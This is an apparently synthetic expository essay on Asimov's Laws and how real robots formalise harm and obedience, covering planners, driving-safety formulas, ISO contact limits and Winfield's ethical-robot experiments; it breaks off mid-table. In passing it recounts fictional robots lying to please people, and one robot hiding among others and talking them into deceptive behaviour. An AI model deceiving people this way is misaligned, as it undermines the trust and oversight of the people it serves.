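# Asimov's Laws of Robotics and the formal decision rules of real robots

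## What Asimov's Laws say and what a formal decision rule is

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules of conduct that the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) gave to the robots in his science fiction. They are short commands in plain English, and each outranks the next: do not harm people, obey them, preserve yourself. Engineers who build real robots work with formal decision rules, which are precisely defined procedures that take the robot's information and return an action or a set of actions it may take. Roboticists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone could or should turn the Laws into such procedures.

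### The Laws and where they came from

As the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* gives them, the three rules come to this:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, and it may not let one "come to harm" through inaction.
2. It must do what human beings order it to do, unless an order "would conflict with the First Law".
3. It must keep itself in existence, so far as it can do this without breaking the First or Second Law.

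Asimov wrote his Laws in response to a story he had grown tired of as a teenager. In the pulp magazines he looked through in his family's Brooklyn candy store, robots regularly turned on their makers. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) quotes his alternative, "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". On this view, a robot is a product like any other and should meet safety standards. *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death* (Brown, 2012) quotes a 1980 essay in which Asimov described his robots as "sympathetic because they couldn't help it".

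The Laws came out of a conversation between Asimov and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*, in December 1940. According to Kirkus Reviews, Asimov had come to pitch a story about a telepathic robot. Asimov later said Campbell had formulated all three Laws, but Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's robot stories. The First Law appeared alone in "Liar!" in May 1941, and the full set followed in March 1942 in "Runaround", a story about a robot stuck between obeying an order and protecting itself.

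In Asimov's stories, the English sentences only summarize the Laws. In *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), an engineer explains that each rule sets up a "potential" in the robot's positronic brain (Asimov's invented computer). This potential pushes the robot towards an action or away from it, and the stronger potential wins. Characters in later stories treat the Laws as part of the mathematics of the brain, so that nobody could design a working robot without them. Asimov never wrote that mathematics down and didn't need to for fiction, but an engineer has to supply it to build a robot. Brown quotes Michael Anissimov, then at a think tank working on safe AI, who remarked in 2004 that turning a set of statements into a mind that follows them is not so straightforward.

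Asimov eventually added a Zeroth Law above the other three, which forbids a robot to harm humanity or, "by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm". He hinted at it in a 1950 story and stated it in the 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*. The First Law then gained an exception for cases where obeying it would violate the Zeroth. According to Clarke, Asimov made this change because a robot under a strict First Law would have to protect a single person even if the survival of everyone else were at stake.

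The Zeroth Law created new problems, and Asimov had his characters raise them. One asks whether anybody can point to humanity or see an injury to it. Another complains that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties, and the Zeroth with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke replies that harm to an individual is also a matter of probability, though harm to whole populations is far harder to estimate. He is right, and the point matters much more for real robots than for fictional ones, because a real robot relies almost entirely on estimates.

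### From sensor to action

Most robots run some version of "Sense Plan Act" control, as the roboticist Alan Winfield (2025) calls it in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*. The robot reads its sensors, estimates its situation, selects an action and carries it out. It repeats this cycle, often many times a second.

Suppose a home-care robot enters a living room and its owner is on the floor. The robot starts with only an array of pixels and some distance measurements. Its software matches these against patterns and produces an estimate, perhaps that the long shape on the carpet is almost certainly a person, with a 20% chance that she is hurt and an 80% chance that she is doing back exercises. The robot selects an action only after it has this estimate, and then turns its wheels or sounds its loudspeaker.

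The robot applies its formal decision rule at the selection step. A decision rule is a function that takes the robot's estimate of its situation, *b*, and returns either one action from the set of actions it could take, *A*, or a smaller set of permitted actions. Engineers call the rule a policy when it assigns an action to every *b* that the robot can represent. The example of the woman on the carpet shows how the several forms of decision rule differ.

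The simplest formal decision rule is an if-then rule: if a person is lying on the floor and has not answered within ten seconds, call the emergency service. Anyone can read it and test it by lying on the floor in front of the robot and not answering. But the rule gives no instruction for cases outside its condition, so the robot would not call for a woman who sits slumped against the sofa, or for one who is lying on the floor but answers in slurred speech.

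A constraint is a condition that every permitted action must meet, whatever the benefit of breaking it. The engineers might cap the robot's speed at 0.3 metres a second whenever it is within a metre of a person. The permitted set is then {*a* in *A* : speed(*a*) ≤ 0.3}, even when the robot is bringing urgent medicine. Constraints rule out actions but don't choose among those that remain. Several constraints together can rule out every action, in which case the robot needs a fallback, a safe state it can enter.

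With a cost function, engineers score every outcome, and the robot takes the action whose expected cost is lowest. If *p* is the probability that the owner is hurt, the expected cost of an action is *p* times its cost if she is hurt, plus (1 − *p*) times its cost if she is exercising. Here are some invented costs for three actions:

| Action | Cost if hurt | Cost if exercising | Expected cost at *p* = 0.2 | Expected cost at *p* = 0.9 |
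|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on tidying | 100 | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| Ask, and wait ten seconds | 10 | 2 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| Call an ambulance | 5 | 20 | 17 | 6.5 |

The robot asks when the probability of injury is 20% and calls an ambulance when it is 90%, switching at about 78%. An engineer could have written this threshold by hand as an if-then rule, but the cost function produces it automatically and produces a new one whenever the costs change. The robot only does the arithmetic. The moral judgments are all in the costs, which here reflect somebody's decision that a needless ambulance is a fifth as bad as ignoring an injured woman.

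A planner looks further ahead by searching through sequences of actions, predicting where each one leads and picking the best. The best sequence might be to approach, ask, wait, and then telephone if no answer comes. Winfield built small research robots that do this over a short horizon. Each contains what he calls a consequence engine, a simulator that predicts the outcome of each candidate action before the robot chooses one. It simulates about thirty candidates every half second and scores the results from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous).

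Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, give scores for a robot's four possible moves when a person is walking towards a hole. If the robot stands still or heads left, it scores 0 and the person scores 10. If it goes straight ahead, both fall in and score 10 each. If it heads right, it bumps into the person at low speed and both score 4. The robot heads right, which is best for the person and also gives the lowest total, 8 against 10, 10 and 20. If the designers had scored a bump at 5 for each party, the total for heading right would have tied with that for standing still.

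Engineers train a learned policy rather than writing it line by line. They might show a neural network thousands of recordings of carers finding someone on the floor, or let it practise in simulation and reward good results, until it maps camera images more or less directly to actions. The network is still a formal decision rule, since the numbers inside it determine the output for each input, or at least the probability of each output. But it contains no written instruction about a person on the floor, and engineers usually have to test the robot in an unusual case to find out how it will behave.

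Working robots can combine these forms. The home-care robot might recognise people with a trained network, plan its route with a cost function, limit its speed near its owner with a constraint and raise the alarm with an if-then rule.

An Asimov-style law, by contrast, is a short moral rule in ordinary language that is supposed to cover every situation. Under the First Law, a robot may not let its owner come to harm through inaction. An engineer implementing this still has to decide how sure the robot must be that she is hurt, how long it may wait for an answer, and whether the embarrassment of a needless ambulance counts as harm. Social Science Space (2025) uses a term from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel to describe what the wording leaves out, saying that every rule carries an "etcetera clause" because its application depends on the context. A formal decision rule gives a definite answer,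 but only for situations the robot can represent. If the vision software recognises people only when they stand upright, the robot will never apply its rule about people on the floor.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Two household robots can behave identically even though ethics enters their design in different ways. In his 2009 essay *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor provides terms for describing the difference.

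An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and the robot camel jockeys that reduced the exploitation of children in Qatar. Every robot that can help or hurt someone is in this category. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety features. Moor mentions cash machines that check the available funds and aircraft systems that warn pilots of a collision. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to varied situations and works out a reasonable resolution when the principles conflict. A full ethical agent does the same and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are Moor's prime example.

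An emergency stop is an implicit case. The button cuts the power because a designer thought about crushed fingers, but the machine does no reasoning about them. Winfield's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015) puts robots that stop when a person walks in front of them in the same class. Moor considers Asimov's robots explicit agents because they consult ethical guidelines before they act. They are also partly implicit, since the Laws are built into their circuitry and they cannot knowingly break them. Moor allows a machine to be more than one kind of agent.

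The rule-checking robot is harder to classify. Winfield argues in the Robohub essay that his machine is explicit, because it simulates the consequences of its actions and chooses among them by a safety rule. He also calls it an "ethical zombie", because it has no choice about minimising harm and cannot justify its actions afterwards. "Explicit" seems generous for a robot with a single principle and a ten-point danger scale, since Moor's definition requires sensitive judgement across a variety of situations. But Moor had already allowed, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects to the whole scale and argues that the weaker kinds are not agents at all. The labels remain useful to engineers even if Wandmacher is right,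 because they separate a machine that is safe by construction from one that works out what is safe as it operates.

Few machines of the explicit kind exist. Winfield wrote in 2025 that there were no real-world ethical robots and probably would not be for some years. Research continues, and *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here* (Scallan, 2026) covers a tutorial on formal ethical agents and robots.

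### Programming, good conduct and intent

Arguments about the Laws often run together three questions that have separate answers.

Programming Asimov's Laws into a robot is one case of a general problem that Fisher, List and colleagues, in *Engineering Moral Machines*, divide in two. Philosophers have to put ethics into a form that a machine could use, and computer scientists then have to make a machine use it. Solving one part does not solve the other. For the woman on the carpet, philosophers would have to define "harm" well enough to compute, and engineers would have to make the robot detect it through a camera in poor light.

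Moor doubts that a robot following the Laws would act well, even if it were programmed correctly. He points out that the First Law might require a robot to roam the world preventing injuries when its owner wanted it at home. A robot assistant might keep interfering with its owner's plans, since most plans carry some risk. If somebody down the street were in more danger, the home-care robot could follow the First Law by leaving a woman who is merely tired.

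The Second Law requires robots to obey "human beings" without saying which ones, so it doesn't settle whose intent a robot should carry out. Clarke quotes one of Asimov's own stories, in which a character asks whether a robot must obey a child or a criminal. In the living room example, the woman on the floor tells the robot not to call anyone, but her daughter, who pays for it, has told it always to call. The manufacturer, which chose the penalties that put the threshold at 78%, wants something different from both.

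## Harm: turning a word into something a robot can compute

The First Law outranks the Second, so a robot has to know what counts as injuring a person before it can consider whom to obey. To follow the opening words, "may not injure a human being", it must be able to recognise human beings, recognise an injury, and predict which of its actions will cause one. Asimov wrote stories about each of these abilities failing. Engineers have mostly replaced harm with something narrower that a machine can check, such as a deleted file, a distance in metres or a force in newtons.

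### Human beings, consequences and kinds of harm

In Asimov's later novels, the people of the planet Solaria teach their robots that only someone with a Solarian accent is human. These robots can attack any other visitor without breaking the First Law as they have learned it. Clarke notes that a designer could just as well define human beings by skin colour or height. A designer can also narrow the definition by accident, for example with vision software that recognises people only when they stand upright.

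In another of Asimov's cases, a human tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and a second robot to serve it. Each robot sees only a harmless step, and the drinker dies of poisoning. Clarke recounts that a character in *The Naked Sun* accuses roboticists of leaving key words out of the First Law, which should say that a robot may do nothing that, "to its knowledge", would injure someone. The longer wording describes the robots correctly, but it also means that a robot with poorer sensors has fewer duties. A robot that knows no first aid could move an accident victim and break the person's spinal cord without violating the Law.

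Even a robot with perfect foresight would have to decide which outcomes count as harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how a robot should weigh physical pain against architectural ugliness or social injustice, and whether a sadist is harmed when someone stops him from tormenting his victim. (He also objects that almost any action carries some tiny risk to somebody, which is a problem for ranking the Laws.) Asimov anticipated part of this difficulty in "Liar!", where a telepathic robot tells people whatever they want to hear because it counts disappointment as an injury.

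### A planner that won't delete the only copy

The first serious attempt to put the First Law into a working formalism concerned software. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software robot, or "softbot", whose user orders it to bring disk use below 90%. It does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. In their other example, a construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves the steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

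In "The First Law of Robotics", Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a score for every state of the world, much like a cost function. They rejected the idea because an agent looking for the best plan may have to examine every plan, while one that accepts any plan meeting its constraints can stop at the first it finds. Instead, they added two kinds of constraint, dont-disturb and restore, to a standard goal-directed planner.

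A dont-disturb constraint protects a condition *C* at every step. Write *W*₀ for a description of the world at the start, and *W*ⱼ for a description of it after the *j*th action in a plan of *n* actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every way θ of filling in the variables in *C*,

if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ.

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on the left guarantees the statement on the right. The condition *C* that protects the user's documents is "*f* is on tape or *f* is a file", where *f* can be anything on the disk. Every existing document meets this condition at the start because it is a file. Deleting a document makes "*f* is a file" false, so *C* then holds only if there is a copy on tape.

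The definition forbids new damage but doesn't oblige the agent to repair old damage. If the constraint is that all of someone's files stay private and one is already public, the agent may leave it public but must not expose any others. Because the agent need not repair anything, it can satisfy any collection of dont-disturb constraints by doing nothing, so these constraints never conflict. Ordinary rules of behaviour can contradict each other, and no algorithm can detect this in every case.

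Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out when the effect would cause a violation. For the command that deletes a document called paper.tex, the answer is "when paper.tex is not on tape". The planner then has four possible repairs:

1. Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner may add it.
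2. Confront: some effects occur only under a condition. If opening a valve floods the kitchen only while the water main is on, the planner may add the action so long as it also plans to have the main off at that moment.
3. Evade: the planner arranges for the violation not to hold once the action is over, for instance by copying the document to tape first.
4. Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

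The planner can't disavow the deletion of paper.tex, because the file exists. It can't confront the effect either, because the command erases the file unconditionally. It must archive the file or refuse to delete it. If there is no tape drive and no other way to free the space, the agent disobeys its user, as the First Law requires.

Each of these checks takes little computation, and its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The search as a whole is less predictable, because a planner that has ruled out the easy solutions may have to search much deeper for a safe one, and may never halt.

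The restore constraint is for messes that are acceptable for a while. A plan for the goal *G* satisfies restore(*C*) if, for every θ,

if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ₙ ⊨ *C*θ or *G* ⊨ not *C*θ.

Only the final state *W*ₙ counts here, and the user's goal takes precedence. An agent may decompress old mail files to search them if it compresses them again afterwards, unless the user asked for them decompressed. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds actions to clean up, giving up on any clean-up that proves impossible. This can fail because the planner might choose an action that leaves a permanent mess when another would have left none, and it won't reconsider that choice. Weld and Etzioni never met this problem in the cases they tried, which they attributed to most actions on a computer or in a kitchen being reversible.

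The guarantee rests on the strong assumptions that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has fully predictable effects. Without complete and correct information, the agent might trust a record that a file is backed up on a tape that is actually blank, and delete the only copy even though every check passed. If other people can act, a colleague might overwrite the tape a minute after the agent makes its backup. And if a command has a 1% chance of corrupting a neighbouring file, the definition cannot represent that probability, so the planner would have to treat the corruption as certain or ignore it.

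Asimov's poisoned-milk scenario can't arise under these assumptions, because the second robot would know what was in the milk. Weld and Etzioni named a changing world and incomplete information as the most important problems they had left open. They also didn't settle how an agent should trade one loss against another. A dont-disturb constraint has no degrees, so it protects a shopping list as strongly as a doctoral thesis, and it protects either one only if somebody thought to include it.

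### A safe distance

A car surrounded by other cars cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and it can avoid ever being surrounded only by staying in the parking lot. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore proposed rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, designed to keep a car from ever causing an accident rather than from ever being in one. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and took the idea from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do things that could hurt others.

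"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" also considers measuring safety by counting accidents. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that an automated car was a thousand times safer, its makers would need to drive it for about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software. A formula avoids this testing, provided that people accept its assumptions.

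The first of their five "common sense" rules is not to hit someone from behind. To make this computable, they define a safe gap by a worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind takes a moment to respond, accelerates throughout that moment, and then brakes only gently. If it still stops in time, the gap was safe. The smallest safe gap is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*,

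or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *u* the speed of the car in front, *t* the response time, *a* the greatest acceleration during that time, *b* the weakest braking the car behind will then apply, and *B* the strongest braking it expects from the car in front.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² in front:

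| Part of the formula | Meaning | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| *vt* | Travel at the original speed before braking | 20.0 |
| ½*at*² | Extra travel from accelerating | 1.5 |
| (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* | Braking from 23 m/s to a stop | 66.1 |
| −*u*² / 2*B* | Travel of the car in front while it brakes | −25.0 |
| *d* | Smallest safe gap | 62.6 |

That is about three seconds of driving, and the gap depends heavily on the braking figures. If the car behind were also guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s², the gap would shrink to 29.6 metres. If we assumed the car in front could stop instantly, it would grow to 87.6 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle these numbers, since more cautious assumptions prevent more collisions but slow traffic. I think regulators should make that decision, but the need for it shows how much of "reasonable care" is still outside the formula.

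Once the gap becomes unsafe, the car may go on accelerating at up to *a* for the response time, but must then brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. From a standstill, it must not set off while the gap is unsafe. This response prevents rear-end collisions because two cars can collide only after the gap between them has become unsafe, and at that moment the car behind still has just enough room to carry it out. *Slow Down, Move Over (2023)* repeats the argument in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and proves the absence of collisions for one car following another.

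When several cars are nearby, the robot calculates the maximum acceleration that each one allows and stays within the lowest limit. This works only because the rules never require a car to speed up. If they required it to accelerate away from a car approaching fast from behind, that could conflict with the need to brake for the car in front.

The proof holds only if its assumptions do. A car that hits a fallen tree decelerates at more than 8 m/s², and a car following 62.6 metres behind may hit it. The formula also has no terms for people or injuries, so a gentle nudge and a fatal crash both count as collisions.

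### How hard a robot may touch someone

A robot arm that hands parts to a worker can't keep its distance, so its designers need to know how hard it may touch someone. In 2016 ISO, the international standards body, published limits on force, pressure and speed in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) describes how it filled a gap in the 2011 safety standards for industrial robots, which hadn't dealt with people and robots working together. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) brought most of the specification into the main standard. The contact limits are in an annex marked "informative", which makes them guidance.

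The limits are based on the pressure at which contact begins to hurt. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces them partly to a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. These measurements give limits for slow, sustained contact, such as a hand caught against a table. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much, because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

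A robot can't wait until it has hit someone to find out the force, so engineers convert the limit into a speed. They treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are *M*, the part of the robot's mass that effectively takes part in the impact, and *m*, the equivalent for the body part. The spring, with stiffness *k*, stands for the tissue. When the spring is fully compressed, it holds an energy of ½*μv*², where *v* is the speed of approach and *μ* = *Mm* / (*M* + *m*). A spring pushing back with force *F* holds *F*² / 2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

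*v* = *F* / √(*kμ*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the force limit is 150 newtons, the stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre, and the masses are 6 kg for the robot and 3 kg for the body part. Then *μ* is 2 kg and the robot may approach at up to about 0.47 metres per second. The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so if the pain threshold is wrong by a factor of two, the speed will be too.

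The quality of the pain data therefore matters, and researchers disagree about it. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) called most of the limits in the 2016 specification preliminary because they rested on unverified figures from a literature survey. They ran an experiment on 112 people to produce better limits, but the 2025 standard kept the old ones, according to Zanella and colleagues. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* provides some independent support for the doubling for brief impacts. It puts the usual ratio at about two, but notes that most earlier studies covered only pinching or clamping.

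Pain is a cautious threshold, since people generally feel pain before they are injured. It also settles Bostrom's question about weighing different harms by excluding nearly all of them. The tables don't cover a worker's fear of the arm or the loss of a job to it. They also omit some physical harm. ISO compares a robot carrying a small hot metal bolt with one carrying a large box of paper tissues, and a burn from the bolt has little to do with the force of contact. This is one reason the standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Engineers have to assess the whole application, including whatever the robot is holding.

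The standard also restricts which people it covers, though ISO's motive is nothing like the Solarians'. It applies to workplaces where the public has no access or only restricted access, and where the people allowed in are working adults. Its limits therefore don't automatically carry over to a child or to the elderly owner of a home-care robot. Hartmann and colleagues list medical robots and domestic products among the exclusions in the companion standard for robot manufacturers.

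### Did the robot harm him?

Constraints like these determine what a robot may do next, but not whether it has already harmed somebody, which an injured person or a court will want to know. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) offers a definition of harm to answer that question and tests it on an automated car.

The car is on a highway and detects a stationary vehicle ahead, which it will hit in 8 seconds. Its designers allow a human driver 10 seconds to take over, so it doesn't alert Bob, who is at the wheel. It steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob. His injuries would have been much worse if it had carried on. Bob says the car harmed him, and that with a warning he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt.

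The obvious test for harm is whether Bob would have been better off if the car had acted differently, but philosophers have long known that such tests fail when a second cause would have had the same effect. In a standard example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack made him no worse off, though it plainly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that allows some of the actual facts to stay fixed during the comparison. One such fact is that the cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

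Their definition of harm scores each outcome for the person from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and adds a default score *d*, the level the person could properly expect. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome scores below *d*.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The action strictly harms the person if, in addition, the alternative would really have led to an outcome at least as good.

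Suppose Bob's outcome scores 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary vehicle, and let *d* be 1. The car didn't hit the stationary vehicle. With that fact held fixed, Bob would have been unhurt if the car hadn't steered into the fence, so steering into the fence caused his injury and harmed him. It didn't strictly harm him, because if the car had actually carried on, it would have hit the vehicle, which scores 0. That conclusion assumes the car had only two options. If the model includes a third, alerting Bob, and Bob is right about his driving, the alternative scores 1 and the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options the car had.

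To build the First Law on this definition, a designer would have to use the strict version. If the only options are to hit the fence or carry on into the obstacle, both harm Bob in the weaker sense, so the Law would forbid both. Only carrying on harms him in the strict sense, so the Law would allow hitting the fence, as most people would want.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) object to the weaker sense for a related reason. They argue that it leaves so much freedom over which facts to hold fixed that it counts harmless actions as harmful. In their view, causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not enough. They compare an action with a default action, such as following clinical guidelines, and regard the strict version as nearly the same as their own.

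Beckers and colleagues reply with the example of a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient, who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If prescribing the drug was the default action, comparing the outcome with the default shows no harm, although the doctor clearly left the patient worse off. This is a good objection if the question is what happened to the patient, but a weaker one if the question is how a robot should choose a treatment, since nobody could have foreseen the reaction.

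A default score is difficult to use because somebody has to choose it. If Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them, Robin misses a benefit, though few people would call that harm. A diner who doesn't tip similarly withholds a benefit from a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, *d* includes the tip, so the diner harms the waiter. In much of Europe, *d* doesn't include it, so there is no harm. The actions and their effects are the same in both places, so a robot waiter's operator would have to tell it the local custom.

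## Harm by inaction: when a robot must step in

A robot arm that never moves stays within ISO's force limits, and a softbot that never acts satisfies every dont-disturb constraint. A robot can also usually obey the first clause of the First Law by doing nothing. The second clause rules this out by forbidding the robot to let a human being "come to harm" through inaction.

To follow the second clause, a robot has to predict what will happen if it does nothing and what will happen under each alternative. If *D*(*a*) is the danger it predicts for a person when it takes action *a*, and *a*₀ is doing nothing, the robot must step in whenever some available action has *D*(*a*) < *D*(*a*₀). It doesn't matter who or what created the danger. The first clause requires the robot to predict only the effects of its own movements, while the second also requires it to predict where people are going, what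 is about to fall on them and whether they have noticed.

### A robot that may stand by

In "Little Lost Robot", a 1947 story that Asimov (1950) reprinted in *I, Robot*, engineers remove the second clause of the First Law. Men at a space station sometimes have to work in weak gamma radiation, which is harmless to them for half an hour but destroys a robot's brain. The nearest robot keeps rushing in to drag them out. The men explain that they are safe, but the robots answer that somebody might forget the time and stay for an hour. The men then order the robots to keep away, but the First Law overrides the Second, which requires obedience. The government then secretly obtains a few robots whose First Law only forbids them to harm a human being.

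Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, sees how a robot could kill a man without breaking the shortened Law. It could drop a heavy weight above him, knowing it is quick enough to catch the weight in time. The Law permits the drop because the robot expects no harm to follow. Once the weight is falling, the Law also permits the robot to change its mind and stand by, because gravity is then causing the harm.

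Real machines can get into the same position. A nursing robot that lifts a patient out of bed must go on holding her, and a rule that always permits it to do nothing would let it drop her. So even a robot with no general duty to rescue people needs a narrower duty to finish anything that would be dangerous to abandon. That duty would close Calvin's loophole without sending robots into gamma fields, because the robots didn't create the fields. Asimov's characters never consider it, and instead destroy the modified robots and go back to normal ones. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that Roger MacBride Allen later included a whole faction of robots without the clause in his authorised sequels, beginning with *Isaac Asimov's Caliban* (1993).

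Calvin's attempts to find a modified robot hiding among 62 normal ones also show how the full clause works. She has a weight fall towards a seated man, and a beam knocks it aside at the last moment. The normal robots lunge forward ten times out of ten, although by the fourth drop they must know he is safe. She then tells them that electric cables in their path will kill them, and none of them moves. A robot that dies on the way saves nobody, so *D*(*a*) is no lower than *D*(*a*₀) and the duty lapses. (The modified robot has talked the others into this reasoning, to avoid standing out.)

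### The robot and the hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a real robot a version of the First Law's inaction clause. They started from Winfield's case of a person walking towards a hole. The robot can save the person only by turning right and colliding with them at low speed. The collision scores 4 for danger to each of them, while a fall scores 10.

A robot programmed only to protect itself would stand still or go left. The team added an if-then rule that puts the person first. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that leaves the person in the least danger, which here means going right.

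The robot therefore breaks the first clause by running into someone in order to satisfy the second. Asimov's wording doesn't establish which clause takes priority when they conflict. This rule resolves the conflict by comparing only the person's scores. If a collision scored 9 for both the person and the robot, the total would be 18, compared with 10 for standing still, but the robot would still collide.

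The team tested the rule on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One, called A after Asimov, had the consequence engine and the rule. Another, called H, played the human. The arena measured 220 by 180 centimetres, and the hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A received the positions of the hole and H from a tracking system. H had no information about the hole and drove straight towards it.

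A's consequence engine ran on a laptop about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in the half second between decisions. Each forecast covered 10 seconds, so A could test about 30 actions per decision, each a point on the floor that it could drive to. Forecasts of 20 seconds would have cut that number to 15. H travelled about 0.7 metres in 10 seconds, so A could predict a fall only when H was within about that distance of the edge.

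On its own, A steered round the hole in every run. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route, cut across H's path and then continued to its goal, and it rescued H every time. A predicted H's movement by assuming a straight line and constant speed, which was never quite accurate, but a new prediction every half second kept the error small. A only had to drive close to H because H was programmed to swerve away from obstacles, whereas a person looking at a phone might not swerve.

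### Two people in danger

The team then added a second stand-in for a human, H2, at the same distance from the hole. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) gives the results of the 33 runs:

| Rescued | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

A saved at least one of the two people in about 58% of runs, even though it had time to save one. With so few runs, the true rate could be between roughly 40% and 75%, but A clearly did much worse than it did with one person.

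The videos showed A dithering, in Winfield's word. It started towards one robot, detected the danger to the other, turned, and ran out of time to reach either. The consequence engine made a new decision every half second and kept no record of the last one. Deciding afresh made single rescues accurate, because each new forecast corrected the errors in the one before. But when two robots were in equal danger, A could abandon a rescue it had already begun.

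A's successes were due to chance. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine detected one danger first. Because the engine ran only twice a second, A could set off before the engine detected the other danger. A then proceeded as if only one person needed rescuing, and in three runs it had just enough time left to rescue the second.

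The team could have programmed A to prefer one robot to the other, but chose not to, arguing that ethicists should write such a rule. That is a reasonable argument for not deciding whom to save, but a less convincing one for letting A dither, since hardly any ethicist would object to finishing a rescue once it has begun. A reader of Winfield's post replied with a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which robots facing an exact tie choose at random and then stick to the choice. They have to stick to it because a robot that chose again at random every half second would still dither.

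### Asimov's Laws on a humanoid robot

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, later built a robot that followed all three Laws. They used two NAOs, humanoid robots that can walk, speak and recognise spoken commands. A red NAO played the human, and a blue one was the robot under test. The blue robot had an ethical governor, a separate module that checks the robot's proposed actions and can replace them. The arena held two small tables, A and B, and the experimenters designated one as dangerous.

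About once a second, the blue robot inferred from the direction of the red robot's head which table it was walking to. It then considered going to A, to B or to one of three points on the red robot's predicted path, leaving out any that it couldn't reach first. It simulated each option, assuming that both robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other. The simulation gave each robot's final distance *d*, in metres, from the dangerous table, which the governor turned into a safety score:

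*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))).

The score is about 0.08 at the dangerous table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres from it and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. The person counts as in danger when the score is 0.75 or below, which means within about 36 centimetres of the table.

The governor applies the Laws when it combines the scores. In *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, an action's value was the robot's safety score plus the person's if the person was out of danger and had given no order. Otherwise, it was the person's score alone. The governor overrode the robot's current goal only if the values of the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2. The 2017 version gives obedience its own score, 1 for carrying out an order and −1 for ignoring it. It also requires the best action to outscore the second-best by 0.2, so that small differences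 don't make the robot switch back and forth.

The robot behaved as the Laws require in all four experiments:

| Experiment | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | It sets out for the dangerous table. The person stands still and gives no order. | Went to the safe table instead |
| Obedience | As above, but the person orders it to the dangerous table. | Went to the dangerous table |
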